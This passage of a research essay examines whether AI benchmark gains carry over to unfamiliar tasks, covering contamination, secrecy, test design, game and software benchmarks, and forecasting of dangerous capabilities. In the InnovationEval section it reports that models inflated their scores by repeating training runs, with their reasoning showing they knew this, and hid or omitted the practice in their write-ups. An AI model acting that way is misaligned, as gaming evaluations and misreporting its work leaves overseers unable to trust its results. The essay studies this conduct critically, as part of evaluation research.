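This measure equals 1 when both tasks make the same mix of demands and 0 when they have no demands in common. It is 0.96 for the two office tasks, 0.84 for chess and theorem proving, and 0.25 for theorem proving and the family quarrel. A tester who wanted a task unrelated to mathematics would therefore do better with the quarrel than with chess. Because the measure ignores the overall level of demand, it rightly counts easy and hard versions of one task as similar.

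Whether two tasks count as unrelated depends on the list of abilities used to compare them. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of list matters little for prediction, so a different list could predict equally well and still rank the pairs of tasks differently. A careful tester would check the selection of pairs against a second list. The first version of ADeLe also covers only text, and few of its questions demand much spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

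### What counts as unusual when the training data are secret

Burnham at Epoch AI pointed out that outsiders cannot tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data, and ADeLe does not solve this problem. A rater can judge how rare a question is on the web or in textbooks, but the atypicality rating would stay the same if a developer had bought 2,000 practice tasks of a rare kind.

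As a partial check, a tester could search Olmo 3's open training data and reject any candidate task found there. A task's absence would be weaker evidence, because a company with a larger budget may have bought or created material that Olmo 3's developers didn't have.

Another approach is to vary the likely amount of training data and keep the rest of the task fixed. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild large software packages from scratch, sometimes in programming languages with little public code. Outsiders can estimate how rare a language is. However, most programming knowledge carries over between languages, so this approach tests generalization only to tasks close to the training data.

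A tester can also invent a task, such as a game with new rules. The training data can't contain examples of the task, but it probably contains parts of it, since most new games reuse old mechanisms. An invented task can also be hard for reasons unrelated to its novelty. If a new game were shown only in blurry pictures, a model's failure might reflect weak image recognition more than poor transfer. Burnham therefore asks for benchmarks that are far from the training data and free of other reasons for models to do badly.

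### Grades of secrecy

A task that is unusual when the tester writes it may be familiar a year later. How long it stays useful depends on what the developer can learn about it.

| What the tester keeps secret | Example | How a developer could still prepare |
|---|---|---|
| The questions, but not the kind of task | The private questions in FrontierMath | Train on other questions of the same kind |
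| Nothing, but the task appeared after training ended | Slay the Spire 2, a video game released in 2026 | Train on older tasks like it, or on the task itself for the next model |
| The particular task, but not its general type | Epoch AI's puzzles from an undisclosed game | Train on many tasks of that type |
| The task's existence | A test that nobody outside the team knows about | Learn of it from queries, staff or contractors |

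Private questions often leak through published transcripts, which later models may train on. Epoch AI therefore blocks automated programs from accessing its transcripts, and for FrontierMath it publishes transcripts for only ten public questions. But as the experiments on duplicates showed, a model can improve a lot on private questions by training on similar ones.

A task made after training ended cannot have been in the training data, if the tester uses the right date. Developers often publish the date when a model's web text ends, but reinforcement learning may continue for months afterwards. New tasks may also resemble old ones. In the October 23, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI used Slay the Spire 2 to check whether models did well at the original game only because they already knew about it. Models know less about the sequel, but knowledge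 of the original should still help.

Epoch AI has not disclosed which game its puzzles come from but says they are analogous to chess puzzles. A developer seeking a better score could train on puzzles from dozens of games and might include the right one by chance. This would take more work than training for a known game and might teach a broader skill.

Keeping a task's existence secret is the strongest protection, but this is difficult when testing commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so the tester has to send every question to the company under test. The company may promise not to train on customers' queries, but outsiders cannot easily check. Staff who noticed an odd new kind of question could also commission practice material for it without copying any items. Balloccu and colleagues (2024), cited in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues,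 2026), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

Testers can avoid this leak by running open models on their own computers. They should also avoid sending a secret task to a commercial model for other purposes. For example, rating the task with GPT-4o, as ADeLe did with public benchmarks, would reveal it to OpenAI.

Repeated use makes a task less useful as a held-out test, even if no question leaks. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and a tester reports each one's score on 100 questions. If every version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the ten will average about 58%. If the developer releases that version, it gains about 8 points on the test without any improvement in ability. Once the result is published, every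 other developer also knows which task to prepare for.

An undisclosed task gives only one clean comparison. If the tester uses it on Model A and then on Model B a year later, queries from the first test may have influenced Model B's training. Testing both models on the same day avoids this, as long as the older one is still available.

### Private benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark saturates when it can no longer separate the best models. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 56 public ones and the four with private test data. They concluded that privacy alone does not prevent saturation.

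Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ − *s*₅, with the standard error of that gap:

saturation = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error)²)

An index close to 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable. The index was 0.92 on MATH-500, where those models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and 0.22 on Humanity's Last Exam, where their scores spanned 11.4 points. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more.

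The index measures how closely the leading scores cluster at one time, so the study did not measure whether private and public benchmarks saturate at the same speed. Scores can also cluster well below 100%. The top models on LiveBench, which replaces its questions regularly, scored around 79% and were about 1 point apart, for an index of 0.99. The index is this high partly because its formula treats a test of *n* questions as if it had √*n*. LiveBench's 1,000 questions count as about 32, and with the ordinary standard error its index would be about 0.70.

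This result could occur in either the contingent or the deep world. In the contingent world, developers train for the kind of task, so hiding the questions makes little difference. In the deep world, models have become more capable in general, so they would do equally well on public and private questions.

The study may also have been too small to detect a benefit from privacy. If private benchmarks saturated at half the 48% rate of the whole sample, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The results also don't apply to undisclosed tasks, because the study included only publicly documented benchmarks.

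### Choosing tasks that current models fail

Benchmark designers often look for tasks that current models do badly, since an easy test would saturate quickly. For example, Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends adding images to the classic format of short questions because models seem weaker at visual and spatial reasoning. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding the limits of current models, but it biases a test of whether scores on different tasks move together.

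Choosing tasks on which the leading models do unusually badly can bias the results in either direction. It lowers the correlation between scores on those tasks and scores elsewhere, which favours the contingent world, as Burnham suspected. But if testers measure gains over time, it can make progress look more general than it is.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% on each of 40 tasks, and its measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its ten lowest scores will average about 44%. If the tester gives the same model new questions on those ten tasks, the average will return to about 50%. If a new model with the same ability took the second test instead, it would appear to have gained about 6 points on average across the ten tasks.

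Testers need some information about how difficult a task is, because a task on which every model scores 0% or 100% is useless. They can get it from older models that will not take part in the study, so that chance errors in those models' scores don't affect the results.

### How many models are enough

The leading developers are few, which limits what correlations between models can show. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation *r* among *n* independent models is

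tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

where artanh stretches the correlation scale so that the error is roughly the same everywhere, and tanh reverses the stretch.

| Models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 15 | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 60 | 0.54 to 0.81 |

With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from zero to nearly one. Longer tests would reduce the noise in each score but would not add models. Adding older models, or several from one developer, would narrow the calculated interval but reintroduce the confounds of release date and shared ancestry.

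Testers can add tasks more easily than they can add developers. With many unrelated tasks, they can measure how much of a typical gain on familiar tasks also appears on unfamiliar ones, without needing a correlation across models.

### A worked design

Suppose a research institute wants to know how much recent progress extends to tasks that developers did not train for. It asks 60 specialists to write one task each, without telling them about the others' tasks. Human raters score what each candidate task demands, and do the same for the main public benchmarks and known training environments. The institute chooses the 24 candidates least similar to those benchmarks and environments and to one another. It adds eight familiar tasks for comparison.

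Each task has 200 new questions with checkable answers. Before making the final selection, the institute screens the tasks by running some old open models on its own computers. It replaces any task on which they score below 20% or above 60%, and uses these models only for screening.

The institute selects six developers and tests each one's latest model and its predecessor during the same two weeks, with the same tools and time limits. It specifies the main result in advance as

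*T* = average gain on the unrelated tasks / average gain on the familiar tasks

*T* should be about 0 in the contingent world and about 1 in the deep world, where the second value assumes that both groups of tasks are equally sensitive to the shared ability on average. The institute also commits to reporting the correlation between developers' gains on the two groups, but gives it little weight because, with only six developers, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have an interval from −0.26 to 0.96.

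The precision of *T* depends mainly on the number of unrelated tasks. Suppose the average gain on familiar tasks is 15 points, and true gains on the unrelated tasks vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 24 unrelated tasks, the 95% interval for their average gain is about ±3.5 points, so the margin on *T* is about ±0.23 if the 15-point figure is exact. With only eight unrelated tasks, the margin would be ±0.46. Doubling the number of questions per task would hardly change either margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks.

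If the average gain on the unrelated tasks were 7.5 points, *T* would be 0.5, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.73. This would be evidence against both worlds in their pure forms and would suggest that about half of the progress carries over.

Before testing begins, the institute publishes a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code that reveals nothing about the tasks but would no longer match if anyone changed the plan. The institute also mixes in some multiple-choice questions whose answers it picked at random. Ability wouldn't help with these, so a model that beat chance on them by a wide margin would probably have seen the answer key.

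After the last test, the institute discloses the tasks and asks each developer to search its training data for the closest material. If any developer finds direct practice for a task, the institute recalculates *T* without that task, as its plan requires. This check depends on the developers' cooperation, and they may refuse or search carelessly. The disclosed tasks can't be reused, so the institute will need new ones for the next generation of models.

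## Results on unusual tasks

No published test yet combines unrelated tasks, secrecy and a same-day comparison of each model with its predecessor, but several recent benchmarks have some of these features. They use odd datasets, obscure games, neglected software or a research result that the models had not been trained on.

### Odd machine-learning problems

*WeirdML* tests how well a language model writes programs that learn from small, strange datasets. In one task, the data are 512 points on a plane. Some trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, the rest are noise, and the program has to identify the shape. In another, the program has to predict the result of a chess game between beginners from the list of moves. The model receives its program's accuracy and any error messages, and can submit four revisions. Each program can run for two minutes on a modest graphics processor,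 and only the most accurate of the five counts.

Developers are unlikely to have trained on WeirdML's exact problems, because its author has described only six tasks in detail and disclosed just the names of the others. But the tasks involve a common kind of work, writing machine-learning code. AI companies employ thousands of people to do this work and want models that can do it for them, so it is one of the subjects that developers train models on most.

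The author later converted the scores into time horizons. Nobody had measured how long people take on these tasks, so the author asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five accuracy levels. A model's horizon is the length of work at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8).

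The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because it would not change if the language models overestimated every task's time by the same factor. The author also estimated times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers. The author's estimates were three times lower than the models' at the 25% accuracy level and eight times lower at the 95% level. Because this gap grows with difficulty, adjusting for it lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months and shortens the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to between 5 and 13 hours.

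The general index rose over the same years, though less evenly. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 on its Capabilities Index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, at 130. GPT-5 came 14 months after that, at 150. The WeirdML horizon shows no such change of pace in 2024, but it includes only a couple of models from before then. GPT-4's score on the index is also uncertain by several points. Neither scale has natural units, so a change of pace in one but not the other means little.

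The agreement over the whole period is weak evidence too. The author fitted the trend to ten successive record-holders, so the horizons were almost certain to rise along with the index. WeirdML is also one of the benchmarks in the index. A better test would compare models of the same age on WeirdML and on an index that leaves it out.

### An obscure board game

Earthborne Rangers is a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose it for EBR-bench because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. The game also consists almost entirely of cards with text, so weak image recognition should not hold models back.

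Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Models played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times, taking notes as they went, and were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an experienced human, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

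Much of the trouble came from "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and expert play about 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, about halfway between the two, but they lasted only 7.7 rounds a day, compared with 5.3 for random play and 15 for expert play. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest.

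Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier because they started better, not because they learned more. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". It thought focused training could probably raise scores on such games, and that AI companies had not made this a priority.

That conclusion is plausible, but unfamiliarity was not the only obstacle. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them a guide with an experienced player's advice. A later, more explicit guide helped more. If a model still plays badly after reading how to play well, some of its difficulty has little to do with unfamiliarity.

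The test settings mattered about as much as the first guide. In long sessions, the software condenses earlier text into a summary to free up the model's working memory. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the software did this at 250,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of near the model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the same change. Some of the differences between models in July may therefore have come from the settings.

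The results changed greatly in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported that it completed all 21 objectives on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid most problems with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how much it could do. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick".

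Such a jump was hard to predict from the index. Lee put Astra at 166 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Later estimates raised Astra to 169. The ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21, and on a benchmark with that slope, a rise of four index points can add at most 21 percentage points to a score. Astra's jump appears to have been much larger. In mid-July, 10 objectives still counted as better than AI.

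The perfect scores deserve some credit, because the best human player in Epoch AI's study used the same card, and models had failed to search for a powerful strategy in July. But a single discovery can achieve all 21 objectives, so they don't count as 21 separate pieces of evidence. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so banning it mostly took an advantage away from Astra.

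Models have continued to improve under the new rules. Epoch AI now says leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best. The human comparison group included only the 13 people who finished the study, all from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators.

Models have also become better at learning from practice. Epoch AI measures this by how much higher a model scores when it has eight practice playthroughs first than when it has only two playthroughs. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained between two and three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* described Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over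 ten playthroughs.

The comparison with humans may understate how well the models did. Epoch AI could not test the same person twice as a beginner, so it subtracted each person's score on the first two playthroughs from their score on the last two. The players knew their first attempts would not count, which may have lowered those scores and made their progress look larger.

The recent gains are weaker evidence of general capability than they would have been in July. The benchmark has been public since then, and developers who run their own models can see the games that testers play on them. Epoch AI also changed the scoring, the instructions and the number of runs over the same period. The obscurity of Earthborne Rangers now protects less well against developers training on it, though none of this shows that any of them did.

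### A famous card game and its sequel

Slay the Spire is also a deck-building game, but it is nearly ten years old and much better known. In Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, a model has to operate the game on screen and make good decisions over a long run. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models could hardly win a run at first, but six months later the best of them won more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

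Models have more room to improve on the hardest setting, where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs, Astra won 17%, and the other models tested won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%.

Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting of the sequel, Slay the Spire 2. That setting is easier than the original's hardest setting, so the higher win rate does not show that Astra plays the new game better. Human results allow a rough adjustment for difficulty. Top players win about 95% of runs in the sequel, so their odds of winning are 3.4 times as high as in the original (19 to 1 instead of 5.7 to 1). If Astra's odds rose by the same factor, it would win 41% of runs in the sequel. It won slightly fewer, which could mean that knowledge of the original helped it a little in that game, but errors in the human estimates could easily account for the gap.

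So memorised advice about one game probably explains little of Astra's success. Practice at card games in general might explain more, because the sequel keeps much of the original's design. A model trained on many deck-building games would improve at both the original and the sequel.

In the first half of 2026, models improved fast at this famous game and hardly at all at the obscure Earthborne Rangers. Fame may not explain the difference, because the two benchmarks measure different things. SpireClimb counts wins, while the July result on EBR-bench measured improvement from one playthrough to the next. A model can get better at a game with each release and still learn nothing during play. Models also made large gains at both games once Astra arrived, so whatever held them back at Earthborne Rangers did not last long.

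### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further than an obscure game by using a collection of small, turn-based games that its designers invented. The player is not told the rules or goals, and has to work out what each object does, guess the aim and then achieve it. The games assume no specialist knowledge, and humans can solve all of them.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports two very different scores for Astra on games that are not public, both of which were records. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored up to 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions.

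With the second setup, Astra also took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI in this way, even once models could finish the games.

Brute force cannot explain these results, because a model trying moves at random would need more actions than a person, and Astra needed fewer. Its notes suggest that it planned several moves ahead, using a compact notation of its own to record the objects, their positions and the effects of each control. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not evidence of human-level general intelligence.

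It is unclear how much of the progress came without targeted training. The private games are held out, but the kind of task is public, and so are some example games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the 99.9% among the model's main achievements, so the company had a reason to prepare for the test. Preparing would not be hard, since a developer could generate thousands of small games with unstated rules and reward a model for solving them. *The Trinity* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, already includes the test itself, ARC-AGI-3, among its 28 training benchmarks.

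If OpenAI did train on such games, the result would still be more than memorisation, since Astra had to work out the rules of games it had not seen. It would be evidence that training on one kind of puzzle helps with new puzzles of that kind, but not that it helps with an unfamiliar job or laboratory. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

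The 37-point difference between the two scores also complicates comparisons over time. A tester who switched setups between models would mistake much of that difference for progress. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with separate labels.

### Less familiar professional software

Games are a convenient source of unfamiliar tasks, but few people would pay a model to play them. In *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for unfamiliar tasks in professional work. They argue that most tests of computer use rely on popular applications and fairly simple tasks. Their benchmark, GauntletBench, has 20 tasks in each of five applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer.

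In June 2026 the best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks. People with no expertise in the software completed over 80%, so the tasks do not depend on professional knowledge.

Agents did far better on better-known software. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use. If computer skills carried over well from one application to another, the gap between scores on the two benchmarks should be smaller. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and OpenAI's results are a few months more recent.

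GauntletBench differs from familiar tests in its tasks as well as its software. Vysotskyi and colleagues chose tasks that require an understanding of graphics, three-dimensional space and events over time, which they considered neglected. An agent that cannot tell which of two objects is in front will fail in the 3D modeller, even if it handles unfamiliar menus well. Separating the effect of poor vision from that of unfamiliar software would require testing agents on the same visual tasks in a popular application. If they failed there too, vision would be the main obstacle.

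The benchmark has results from only one point in time, so it cannot yet show whether progress on neglected software follows the general trend. That software may not stay neglected for long, since OpenAI's examples of Astra's computer use include a circuit board alongside tax forms and spreadsheets.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval asked models to solve an AI research problem using a solution they had not read about. The solution Epoch AI had in mind was SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 to have seen the paper. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and told it to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one.

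Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the human result. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from irrelevant sources, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to.

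Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Neither explained it properly in its write-up, and Sol did not mention the repeats at all. An automatic grader that recorded only the best score would have credited them with an invention.

The newer models could not provide a fair comparison because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. The task had stopped being novel by the time Owen and Bye had built it and written up the results. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the technique, without acknowledging its source. Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory, so a rise from Sol to Astra on this test could be mistaken for growing inventiveness.

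Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 knew the answer but did not match the original paper, and neither did Claude Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Coming up with a new idea was therefore only part of the difficulty. If a model that has the solution also struggles, a low score from a model that has never seen it doesn't show how far that model's skills transfer.

This test covered one technique and a handful of models, but other open-ended tests had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work,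 including the two models at the top of Epoch's general index. None of the six met the organisation's standard for employees.

However, scores can be low and still move together. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, and openly available models struggled even with well-defined tasks. That is close to the order on the general index. Although all the models fell short of the standard, the generally stronger ones seem to have come closer to it.

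### The cases side by side

| Test | Result | Compared with general indexes | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | Time horizon doubled about every five months from 2023 to 2026 | Rose with them | Close to heavily trained work |
| EBR-bench, before the card ban | Astra completed every objective on over half its attempts | Jumped for a narrow reason | One card accounts for the perfect scores |
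| EBR-bench, learning from practice | None in July 2026, later almost as much as humans | Lagged, then rose quickly | Public since July, with changing methods |
| Slay the Spire | From rare wins to 98% in six months at the basic difficulty | Rose quickly | Famous game, and the sequel is similar |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software | Set records during a small rise in the index | Developers can train on similar games |
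| GauntletBench | Best agent completed 19.1% in June 2026 | Lagged | Visual difficulty, and only one date |
| InnovationEval | 15% of the human method's gain | Lagged | One technique, which newer models knew |

Of these tests, WeirdML best fits a deep world, but developers also have the most reason to train on its subject. Among the less familiar subjects, the large gains are all in games, and Astra accounts for many of them. Astra did not improve everywhere at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol 56% to 37% on Terminal-Bench v4.0 but lost 68% to 72% on DeepSWE, another coding test. Lee's estimates put Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

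One possible explanation is that Astra became much better at a broad skill that long games share, such as working out rules and keeping useful notes over hundreds of moves. Process overlap theory describes skills of this kind, and they should help with many jobs. OpenAI may instead have trained Astra on a large collection of games, in which case the three game benchmarks are closer to one observation than three.

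Low scores on GauntletBench and InnovationEval do not settle the matter either. We would expect such scores on neglected work in the contingent world, but both benchmarks were built to find tasks that models do badly, and neither has yet produced a clean comparison between successive models. Running GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on GauntletBench with the same software would be a start. If Astra's progress came mainly from practice at games, its lead over Sol should be much smaller in a flight analyser than in Slay the Spire.

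## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from general capability

Dangerous abilities are those that could help people cause severe harm, such as the ability to turn a flaw in widely used software into a working attack. Tests for these abilities are expensive and can't be run on models that don't exist yet. Forecasters therefore try to predict dangerous abilities from general capability, which many more benchmarks measure and which has risen fairly steadily. How well this works depends on how closely each dangerous ability tracks general capability.

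### From an index to a date

The forecaster first fits a line to the index of the leading models over time:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ + *vt*

*C*₀ is today's level and *v* is the rise per year. The forecaster then takes models that have both an index and a score on a test of the dangerous ability, and fits an S-shaped curve from one to the other. The curve gives the index level *C*\* at which a model should reach a score that counts as dangerous. The predicted date is

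*t*\* = (*C*\* − *C*₀) / *v*

Suppose the leading models score 170 on general capability and gain 15 points a year, and the curve reaches the dangerous score at 190. The forecast is that they will reach the dangerous score in 20/15 years, or 16 months.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the curve that predicts a particular test score from general capability. Earlier scaling laws predicted performance from training compute, so researchers had to train one family of models at several sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. The first principal component of the models' benchmark scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and within each family it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability,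 but a single curve predicted task scores from capability for all of them.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" tested its method by fitting curves to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. This worked well on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump suddenly from near chance. The curves, published in May 2024, also held up well when checked four months later against 20 newer models. The test most relevant to dangerous capabilities accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models, but it held out only two models on one agent benchmark and one on the other. The method also used three components rather than one, and programming skill had a large weight in the agent predictions, so a single index of general capability might have done worse.

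In the same year, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely hazardous knowledge follows general capability. They calculated a general score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks, then compared it with the models' scores on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper gives them as negative numbers because it counts hazardous knowledge as a lower safety score.)

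These correlations probably overstate how well an index predicts danger. WMDP tests what a model knows, and several of the 12 benchmarks also test knowledge, including medical knowledge, but carrying out an attack takes other skills. The wide range of model sizes, from half a billion to well over 100 billion parameters, also raises the correlations. A correlation of 0.875 in the full sample would fall to 0.67 among the leading models if they varied half as much in general capability but scattered just as widely around the trend.

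### How a 2025 forecast fared

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They fitted each method to older models and predicted the scores of the best newer ones on six benchmarks. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a measure of general capability first, then using it to predict scores, reduced the error to 8.2 points with the first principal component as the measure and 9.5 points with the Chatbot Arena rating. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison provides little evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

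They then used Arena ratings, which were available for nearly all leading models, to forecast three tests of agents.

| Test | Score | Forecast date | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% in April 2026 |

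The software forecast was very accurate, but the date the threshold was reached depends on who runs the test. Anthropic reported 93.9%, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured 89.6%, just short of the threshold.

The hacking forecast was at least eight months late, and the outcome came at or before the early edge of its interval. One likely reason is elicitation, the work testers put into getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools and supporting software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with simple software and 62.2% with the best public software. Pimpale and colleagues had many such improved results for SWE-bench but few for Cybench, so their hacking curve started too low. They had also warned that ignoring models' growing use of computation while answering might make the forecasts conservative.

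A second possible reason is that developers began training for cybersecurity after the forecasters fitted their curve. Two outcomes are too few to tell, especially since both come from the same model.

The third forecast shows how uncertain this method can be. It predicted expert-level performance on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, but its interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is wide enough to be consistent with almost any outcome.

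### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves uncertain

Part of the uncertainty comes from the imperfect correlation between the index and the dangerous ability. If they correlate at *r*, the index leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance in the ability unexplained, and the typical prediction error is √(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if the forecaster ignored the index and always predicted the average. For *r* = 0.7, 51% of the variance is unexplained, and errors are 71% as large.

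To turn this into a range of dates, let *σ* be the standard deviation of the index among the models used to fit the curve. A typical error on the hazard test is then equivalent to being wrong about the model's index by

*σ*√(1 − *r*²) / *r*

This applies once the logarithmic transformation has straightened the S-shaped curve. Dividing the typical error in index points by the annual rise *v* converts it to years. In the earlier example, the leading models gain 15 points a year and the forecast puts the crossing 16 months away. If *σ* is 10 points and *r* is 0.7, the typical error is 10.2 index points, or 8.2 months. The 95% range is about 16 months either side of the forecast, so the crossing could come at any time in the next 32 months.

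| Correlation | Variance left unexplained | Error compared with no index | 95% margin on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | ±27 months |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | ±16 months |
| 0.8 | 36% | 60% | ±12 months |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | ±8 months |

These margins assume that the forecaster knows exactly how fast the index will rise. The central forecast would move from 16 months to 20 if the index rose by 12 points a year instead of 15, and to 12 months if it rose by 20 points a year.

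The range also applies to only one developer, but the public is at risk as soon as any developer's model crosses the threshold. A central forecast for a typical model is therefore too late for when the danger first appears. Suppose six developers' models have the same index and independent errors. On average, the model that most exceeds its prediction will be about 1.27 standard deviations above it, so the first crossing should come in about 6 months instead of 16.

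### What the two worlds imply for warnings

In Burnham's deep world, a rise in the index is also a sign of dangerous capabilities that nobody trained for or thought to test. Forecasters still have to estimate how strongly each capability depends on the index, but that relationship should stay fairly stable across model generations.

In the contingent world, a dangerous ability rises with the index only while developers train for it about as much as for everything else. If a developer starts buying hacking environments for training, its model can cross a danger threshold while its index score barely moves. Two models can both score 170 on the index when one is dangerous in cybersecurity and harmless in biology and the other is the reverse. Useful warnings would have to come from evidence of what developers train on, such as training records and purchases.

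Dangerous capabilities are harder to forecast from general capability when they also have a legitimate use. Companies want models that find flaws in their own software, so developers have a commercial reason to train a skill that attackers can also use. They have much less reason to train a model to plan a biological attack, although training for drug discovery might improve some of the skills involved.

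### The source of Mythos Preview's hacking skill

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case for comparing the two worlds. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to selected partners so they could secure their software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment.

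Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic say the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They also tested the model on previously undiscovered flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Such flaws cannot have been in the training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers, though it may have practised on similar tasks.

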